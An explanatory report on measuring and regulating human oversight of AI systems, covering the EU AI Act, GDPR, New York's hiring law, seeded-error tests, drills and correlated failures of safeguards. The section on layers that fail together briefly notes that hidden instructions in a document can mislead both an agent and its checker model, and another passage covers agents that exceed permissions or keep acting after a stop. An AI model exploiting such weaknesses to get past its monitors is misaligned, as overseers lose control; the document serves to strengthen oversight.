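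Reliability in this study also could not exceed the reviewers' accuracy (h) of 90%, because the agents were less accurate than that on the cases they decided without review. To reach a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of cases. The 76% target is also low for medicine, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong.

An organisation that adopts READY should therefore test its own reviewers before release, using the cases the agent would send them, and keep checking them after release.

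### Safety cases

No single test covers everything that matters, so developers in some industries combine their evidence in a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver", and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check:

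- The car detects pedestrians at night. The evidence might be offline tests and silent running.
- It stops safely if a sensor fails. The evidence might be hardware-in-the-loop tests.
- Remote staff answer its questions in time. The evidence might be response times from a limited release, on the assumption that a power cut won't make hundreds of cars ask at once.

Writing down the assumption lets critics check it against events such as the San Francisco power cut. Waymo says it assesses every new software release against set criteria, and that its safety case explains why the system poses no unreasonable risk.

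A safety case can also become a way to defend a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for decades must be safe. Companies can reduce this risk by paying independent reviewers to look for reasons the system is unsafe.

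### When an update invalidates the tests

Test results apply to the version that developers tested. Waymo's crash figures combine many software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few to assess each one. The average could therefore hide a worse crash record in a recent version.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, so each version drives 16 million miles. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 11. The company would soon notice a version as bad as human drivers, but it would learn almost nothing about deaths, since even human drivers would cause only about 0.17 deaths over that distance.

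A fault that affects only one situation is harder to notice than a general one. Federal investigators suspect that one Waymo release made cars pass stopped school buses, and a fault like that might not change the overall crash rate. Developers therefore keep a collection of situations in which earlier versions failed and test every new version on them. They can also release an update to a few cars first and keep the previous version ready in case they need to restore it.

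Chatrath and colleagues suggest that the amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. If an organisation only raises its reliability target, it can recalculate from existing records. If it changes what counts as a correct result, it can rescore the old runs, provided the records are detailed enough. If the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes materially, it has to rerun the tests.

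A deployer can follow these rules only if it knows about the change. If a provider replaces the model behind an online service without notice, the deployer's tests no longer apply, and the deployer may not realise. Contracts should therefore let the deployer keep using a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

### Monitoring for drift

A system can also get worse without an update. The hospital tool missed small bleeds on scans from a new machine because those scans differed from earlier images.

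The most direct way to detect drift is to check a sample of outputs against the right answers. If the tool's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the hospital would have to check about 390 scans for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 50 scans a week, that takes about eight weeks. If only one of ten scanners has the problem and the sample covers them equally, the hospital checks five scans a week from that scanner and needs about a year and a half to detect the change.

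Changes in the tool's inputs and outputs can be detected sooner, because nobody has to establish the right answers first. If the tool normally flags 10% of scans but flags only 20 of the first 400 (5%) from the new machine, something has probably changed. The cause may be harmless, such as healthier patients, so a radiologist still has to look at the images.

The hospital can find a problem with the new machine much faster by checking most of its scans in the first weeks. But if the total number of checks stays the same, the hospital will take longer to detect drift on the older machines.

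## What do laws and compliance frameworks require?

A busy hospital may be tempted to stop checking most of the scans from a new machine because the checks take radiologists' time. Laws and compliance frameworks make someone answerable for keeping such safeguards going. The most detailed law is the EU AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems have a use listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Others are regulated products, or safety components of them, that need an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The Act does not cover military systems.

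### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

Article 14, in the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
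- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

A tester can check an override or a stop button in an afternoon, but it is much harder to check whether reviewers are aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much anyway, since warning reviewers about the bias has had mixed results in experiments.

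Article 14's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. The untrained volunteers in the face recognition experiment accepted 21% of false matches at the strict setting. If two such people judged independently, both would accept about 4%. But each volunteer also failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches, so the pair would confirm only 44% of those. In practice, if one reviewer accepts a false match, the next is more likely to accept it too, so the second check would catch fewer false matches than if their judgments were independent.

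Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

"Support" could include enough time for each case, but the article does not specify this. Utah's draft law on clinical AI is clearer on this point.

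### How the duties fit together

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and an employer with 20,000 applicants a year buys it. The main duties work as follows:

1. Under Article 9, the provider identifies foreseeable harms, such as ranking women too low. It reduces them as far as it can through design, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before selling the software, it tests it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
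2. Under Article 15, it states the software's accuracy in the instructions.
3. Under Article 14, it gives recruiters the means to interpret a ranking and reverse it.
4. Under Article 12, it makes the software record events automatically, so that both companies can trace problems.
5. Under Article 26, the employer appoints trained recruiters as overseers, tells applicants that it uses the system and watches how it performs. If it discovers that the software has begun to rank women lower, it stops using it and tells the provider, which has to reassess the risk.

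These articles don't set a maximum error rate for the software or a minimum detection rate for the recruiter. The accuracy stated in the instructions is for the software alone, but the final result also depends on her detection and false-override rates. Article 26 requires her employer to monitor the system but does not expressly require it to measure either rate.

The rule on logs is also fairly weak. The deployer must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the earlier example of a hospital with ten scanners, routine checks took about a year and a half to detect a fault on one machine. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have those from when the fault began.

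### New dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that it adopted on 8 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

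The amending law also relaxed a training duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

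The law gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, the provider has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

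The European standards bodies have finished one standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, accepted comments on it until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European bodies also sent out draft standards for risk management and logging for comment in May. Providers can therefore follow an official standard for their internal procedures, but not yet for human oversight measures such as the design of a reviewer's screen.

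### Does a human reviewer take a system out of the rules?

An employer's ranking software can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. High-risk systems need human oversight, so having it can't also be a reason to exempt them.

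Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. The draft treats the agents as one system when their combined purpose is high-risk, as when one reads CVs, another scores them and a third writes rejections.

The Act exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. Software that sorts applications into folders by job title might qualify. The exemption never covers software that profiles people, for example by scoring their suitability. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

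The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The consultation closed in the summer, but the European Commission's page for the guidelines still has only the draft. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to comply with the duties.

### When a human step is too thin to count

European law gives people some protection from automated decisions, whether or not they involve AI. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

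Green objected that a nominal human step is enough to avoid a rule that covers only fully automated decisions. Data protection authorities partly addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

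In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with her score. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how scoring worked, but kept secret how it weighted the factors. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

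The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no effective remedy, because the agency would not be responsible for it and the bank would not know how the agency calculated the score.

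The judgment sets no threshold for how often a bank must follow the score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it. As with approval prompts, a high agreement rate alone can't settle the question. Better evidence would be what the clerk looked at, how long she took, and whether she refused some applicants with good scores or accepted some with poor ones.

An appeal court in Amsterdam looked for this kind of evidence in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

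### Voluntary frameworks and bank supervision

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but many American organisations use NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It divides the work into four functions: governing the use of AI by assigning responsibility, mapping where each system will operate and whom it may affect, measuring the risks, and managing them in order of priority. It also recommends that organisations define, assess and document their procedures for human oversight. The framework is voluntary and has no official certificate, so companies that say they follow it can do very different amounts of work.

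Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation has a working management system for AI, including policies, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct failures. The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of a particular product. A hospital could reasonably prefer a certified supplier, but would still need to test the supplier's head-scan tool. The certificate also does not create a presumption that a product complies with the AI Act.

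Banks have the longest experience with such rules because they used statistical models to set prices and judge borrowers well before language models existed. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are informed, independent of the model's developers and influential enough to force changes. These people test the model's logic, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened, which can show, for example, that a model underestimates loan defaults.

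Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a shorter, more flexible version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the core practices but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which regulators consider too new and fast-changing. Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their general duties, but they have no specific advice on the systems that are hardest to validate. Misleading summaries, for example, are much harder to count than loan defaults.

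### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

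The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. This may simply give the auditors time to prepare, but if a company can choose its auditor and help define the audit before the standards exist, it may get an easier audit. The arrangement's value will depend on what the auditors can see, whether they publish their findings and what happens after a bad report.

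The accord also concerns companies that develop AI, many of whose customers deploy it. An audit of OpenAI's internal controls may show whether the company tests its models properly, but it will not show whether a benefits office gives its staff enough time to check the output.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

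The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not require it to change or abandon the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

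The figure can also hide a disparity at one employer, because an employer may use an audit that pools its data with other employers' data. Suppose two companies each assess 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool selects 300 men and 150 women at the first company, and 100 men and 200 women at the second. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the first company, but the pooled ratio is 0.875, which looks acceptable.

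In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether job applicants could find employers' audit reports and notices to applicants. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters use the score as just one factor among several, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

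New York's law and the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement very differently. New York's law does not cover a tool if a recruiter has enough influence over the decision. This gives employers a reason to overstate how much judgement their recruiters exercise.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. It left key terms unclear, including which tools it covers and who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors also depended on employers and software vendors for data. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but they help explain why the students found so few reports.

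Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, staff sent three quarters of their calls about hiring tools to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

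None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. They show that a disclosure law can produce very little disclosure if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and nobody checks. Penalties were also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. The AI Act is likely to have more effect because breaches of its high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). But it also lets providers make the first judgement about whether a system is high-risk and, for most listed uses, assess their own compliance.

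### Records, responsibility and paperwork

Mandatory records can reveal information that companies would not otherwise publish, such as the crash reports that researchers used to assess Waymo's cars. But leaving out even one item, such as the mileage of Waymo's competitors, can prevent outsiders from judging a system's safety.

Rules can also place responsibility on the organisation that can fix a problem. If an overworked recruiter approves a biased ranking, the employer that assigned her the work may be responsible under Article 26, and the vendor that designed the screen she used may be responsible under Article 14. This partly answers Elish's concern about moral crumple zones.

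But an organisation can produce documents much more easily than it can improve its decisions. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she may decide, when she should intervene, whom she should contact and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records are more useful than a chart because an inspector can check them against real cases, but they would not show how many errors the reviewer misses.

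Regulators can reduce pointless paperwork by requiring evidence of results. An employer could report how many planted errors its recruiters caught and how many correct rankings they wrongly changed, instead of describing their training at length. These figures would be harder to produce and could embarrass the employer, which may be why companies seldom publish them voluntarily.

### The dispute over cost and delay

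Estimates of what the AI Act will cost differ widely. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years in Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion estimate misused their numbers. They argued that the highest costs apply only to high-risk systems from companies that do not already take similar measures.

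All of these figures are forecasts, and the Commission's estimate for human oversight looks low. The Commission expected oversight to cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or 4,000 checks of three minutes each. The employer with 20,000 applicants could therefore check one in five. To check them all, it would have to spend about €40,000 or accept much quicker checks. Otherwise, it would have to choose carefully which cases to review.

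Companies had good reason to want more time, since they would otherwise have had to design products before the standards existed and perhaps redesign them later. According to Regulation 2026/1744, keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, and several countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported relief among banks, which use AI for high-risk purposes such as credit scoring.

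The delay also means that job applicants assessed by these systems must wait another 16 months for the protections, and some may wait much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its ranking software by November 2027 and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but those for private employers have no final deadline.

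The case for delay is strongest for the provider's design duties, which depend most on technical standards. It is weaker for much of Article 26, because an employer can choose a competent reviewer, give her the authority to reject a ranking and keep the logs without a European standard.

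## How can an operator tell whether a safeguard works?

An employer can appoint a competent reviewer, keep every log the AI Act requires and still not know how many errors the reviewer catches. The most common records, such as signatures and override counts, look much the same whether review is careful or careless. Tests using cases where the right answer is already known usually provide better evidence.

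### Why sign-offs and override rates mislead

A signature on a decision doesn't show whether the reviewer examined it, because careless and careful approvals can look the same in the files. Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare claimants' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because of targets for how many to issue.

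The same process can include both real and nominal human review. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that a hiring manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but reject low-scoring candidates with a click. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

Override rates alone also don't show whether reviewers catch errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 50 agrees with the system 95% of the time and leaves no errors. A reviewer who overrides 50 decisions at random agrees with it just as often but leaves about 95 errors.

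A low override rate may also reflect pressure from managers. Polish employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support each job seeker should get. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an algorithm's output, but only as a starting point for investigation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The reasons for overrides are more informative than the count. In an example from AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, although she had a dentist's appointment. Overriding that flag corrects for missing information, and a better model would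 help only if it received that information. ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it.

### Fictional threats in airport X-ray images

Airports have long had a way to test people who look for rare problems. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener makes her decision as usual, then learns whether she caught or missed a fictional threat. The insertions also give her more threats to find and let the airport calculate her hit rate, the share of fictional threats she detects.

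*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below the minimum rate must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an unlikely angle, or was where nobody would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase, because a cluttered bag offers more believable hiding places.

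Unrealistic threats are generally easier to find, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real ones screeners would catch. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher rates also tend to do well on a separate certification test. The ratings may also understate the problem, because screeners rarely see real bombs and could report only the flaws they noticed.

Frequently inserting test threats affects the detection rate as well as measuring it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An airport that stopped inserting test threats therefore could not assume that its screeners would keep the same hit rate.

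The hit rate also ignores false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a flagged bag usually goes for a second search. A screener can raise her hit rate by flagging more bags, but the extra searches make queues longer.

### Seeding errors among an AI system's outputs

The EDPS suggests using threat image projection to keep people who oversee automated decisions alert. The ICO and AP recommend something similar under the name "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives its reviewers misleading information. For an AI system, the test could work as follows:

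1. Someone outside the review team collects errors that the system has really made, together with the right answers.
2. She adds them to the ordinary queue at unpredictable times, in the same format as other cases.
3. The software records whether the reviewer noticed each error and whether she corrected it properly.
4. A separate control stops every seeded case before it can affect anyone.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors. The measured detection rate is 80%, but another 100 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

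[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 71% to 87%. At the same 80% rate, the interval would be 58% to 92% with 20 seeded errors and 76% to 84% with 400.

Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If ten people share the 100 errors equally and one reviewer catches six of her ten, the confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 31% to 83%, so her manager cannot tell whether she is worse than the group.

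The interval also covers only chance variation, and assumes that the seeded errors resemble real ones. Suppose half of the 100 seeded errors are wrong figures, of which reviewers catch 48, and half are omissions, of which they catch 32. If most of the system's real errors are omissions, the true detection rate is below 80% and could be as low as 64%. The mix of seeded errors should therefore match the mix the organisation finds in its own cases, although no seeded test can cover a kind of error that nobody has discovered.

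Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. If they aren't told about the tests, the first person to discover a planted case may reasonably feel that her employer tricked her, and colleagues may start to dismiss real errors as tests.

### A second opinion on real cases

An independent second review can find errors that nobody thought to plant. The organisation draws a random sample of finished decisions and has another qualified person judge them from the original documents. If the second reviewer finds 8 wrong decisions among 400, the error rate after review is about 2%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 4%.

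The EDPS distinguishes two ways to have a second person review a case. In a sequential review, she sees the first decision before confirming or challenging it, which can bias her toward it. In a parallel review, both people judge the case without knowing the other's view. Parallel review is better for measurement, but it takes longer because the second person has to assess the case from the beginning.

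When two people review the same cases in parallel, an operator can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 30 of the second's 36, or 83%. If she caught the same share of all errors, there were 40 × 36 / 30 = 48 in total. Together they found 46 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

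The EDPS notes that checking a sample of finished decisions may miss errors that affect a small group, and that a decision may already have done harm by the time someone checks it. It recommends representative samples and more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An organisation that checks risky cases more often has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

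### Is the review better than no review?

An operator can test human review most directly by choosing cases at random to go through without it and comparing their error rate with that of reviewed cases. If the error rate were 5% without review and 3% with it, the operator would need about 1,500 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would leave about 1,500 people without the safeguard, which may be unlawful or clearly unethical.

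For yes-or-no decisions, an operator can test review with much less work. The software saves its own answer before the reviewer sees the case, and a second person later checks a random sample of the overrides. Each correct override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is equivalent to the net-benefit condition from the experiments, but nobody has to find the errors that reviewers missed.

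If 68 of 100 sampled overrides are right and 32 are wrong, review removes 36 more errors per 100 overrides than it adds. The organisation has to decide whether that is worth the staff time, and whether the errors removed and the errors added are equally harmful.

The method suits a reviewer who checks a finished answer. It works less well for an agent that someone can interrupt halfway through a task, because the interruption changes everything the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot simply replay saved runs in these cases. They have to run or simulate the task again with each form of oversight.

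### Review times, access logs and incident reports

A very short review time, such as the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, is strong evidence of a problem. A long one proves little, since a case can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone. Review times are more useful alongside records of which documents the reviewer opened. But if managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will wait before clicking, so it is better to use review times to choose cases for a second look.

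An access-log audit compares what a system is permitted to do with what it has done. If an agent has 40 permissions and has used only 12 in the past three months, the operator should ask why it needs the other 28. Some may be needed only for a yearly task, and the operator can grant those when the task is due.

The auditor also has to check that the controls and the log work. A log with no blocked attempts might mean that the agent never tried anything forbidden, or that nothing would have stopped it. The auditor should try a harmless forbidden action from the agent's own account, such as opening a dummy file outside its folder. The control should block the attempt, and the log should record it. This test matters because an intended restriction may not be in place. Anthropic, for example, ran tests that were meant to be offline but had internet access. Even a complete log cannot show whether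 a permitted action was sensible.

Incident reports track actual harm more closely than the other measures, but they depend on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. Near misses, in which someone stopped an error just before it caused harm, are more common than accidents and so reveal patterns sooner. If a hospital makes reporting easier and near-miss reports rise from two a month to eight, safety may not have changed. An operator should divide the counts of accidents and near misses by the number of cases, because a busy month can produce more of both even if the risk per case is the same.

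Operators can also use seeded errors to measure under-reporting. If reviewers catch 80 planted errors that the rules require them to report, but file reports on only 20, the incident system probably receives reports on about a quarter of the real errors they catch.

### Practising a stop and a rollback

To find out whether a stop button works, staff have to press it in a drill. The drill should measure how long staff take to notice the simulated fault, how long the person on duty takes to decide what to do, and how many actions the system completes after the stop order. The last measurement matters because an agent may have already queued 200 emails, and stopping the model does not necessarily stop the mail server from sending them.

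The operator also has to define a safe state. For a machine, this may be standstill. Langer and colleagues note in their report on the Dagstuhl seminar that the safe state is less obvious for a system that matches applicants to jobs. If the employer stops the ranking software, applications pile up and deadlines pass. The drill should therefore include handling some applications by hand. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the fallback has to last while developers repair the AI.

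A rollback drill tests whether staff can restore earlier data or software. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the company's main database. According to the company, its regular backups had been failing without anyone noticing, because the emails that should have reported the failures never arrived. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. A rollback drill would have exposed the backup failures beforehand.

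Drills tend to make a safeguard look better than it is, because staff often know about them in advance and hold them at a quiet time. An occasional unannounced drill on a night shift is more informative, provided the fallback has already passed an announced one. A plant or hospital may have to practise on a simulator or one isolated unit.

### When three layers miss the same error

Suppose a system has three safeguards in a row, such as an automatic check, a reviewer and an auditor, and each misses 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, 1 in 1,000 errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

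Now suppose that 5% of errors defeat all three safeguards for the same reason. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining errors. The share that gets through is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

Because the three layers share a weakness, about 5% of errors would get past all of them, 50 times as many as if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. A different kind of check that caught only half of the errors caused by this weakness would cut the total almost in half.

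Testing each layer separately would not reveal a shared weakness, because each layer would detect 90% of errors whether or not the weakness is shared. The operator has to send the same seeded errors through the whole chain. With 100 errors, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets past all three layers if they share a weakness that makes them all miss the same 5% of errors, but only about a 10% chance if the layers fail independently. This test works only if the seeded errors include the kind that all three layers miss.

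Joint failure is common even when people try to avoid it. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

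In deployed AI systems, layers can fail together for several reasons:

- **The same account of events.** A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of its work will miss whatever the summary leaves out. At Minab, the targeting software and the military database both listed the school as a military site.
- **Similar models.** A checker built on the same model as the agent may find the same wrong answer convincing. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.
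- **The same attack.** Hidden instructions in a document can mislead both the agent that reads it and a model that checks the agent's work. Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers may also target the oversight arrangements themselves.
- **Reliance on each other.** When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, so that each might leave a problem to the other.
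- **The same overload.** A power cut can make hundreds of robotaxis need help at once and also slow down the people who help them.

A person and an automatic checker may have fairly different weaknesses. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, 110 commands got past both the tester and the classifier, only slightly more than the 100 or so expected if their failures were independent.

### What is still hard to measure

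Gaube and colleagues leave open how to evaluate in practice whether oversight reduces harm. They also ask when it is reasonable to make people responsible for oversight and what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't possible.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why compliance is hard to test. An auditor can quickly check that "the overseer has received adequate training", but the training may not help the overseer find errors. An experiment with real overseers gives better evidence, but it needs specialists, takes time and may not apply to another workplace. The paper suggests using a checklist first, then an experiment where the checklist results are unclear. This saves money, but a poor reviewer whose paperwork is in order would pass the checklist, so high-risk systems should also have at least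 a small test with deliberately planted errors.

Some questions have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. An employer can still test whether its recruiters are consistent by mixing in pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The test can reveal unequal treatment without settling which applicant deserves the job, but it won't detect a rule that disadvantages women indirectly, such as a penalty for career breaks.

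Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. It should therefore write down its targets before it sees the results. If reviewers cannot meet the targets with a realistic caseload, the organisation should narrow what the system may do or stop using it.

### A measurement plan for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a week, of which 5% are wrong, and ten caseworkers check them all. The office expects its caseworkers to catch 80% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct drafts. That would reduce the number of wrong decisions from 50 a week to 29. Before launch, it adopts this plan:

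| Measure | Amount | Result that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 10 a week | Caseworkers catch fewer than 79 of 100, which puts the lower end of the interval below 70% |
| Parallel second review | 40 random decisions a week | More than 4% are wrong over ten weeks |
| Check of overrides | 20 a week | Half or more are wrong over ten weeks |
| Stop drill | Every three months | A letter goes out more than five minutes after the order to stop |
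| Rollback drill | Every three months | Staff cannot restore the previous version and the case records within a day |
| Access-log audit | Every three months | The agent has a permission it doesn't need, or the log misses a test action |
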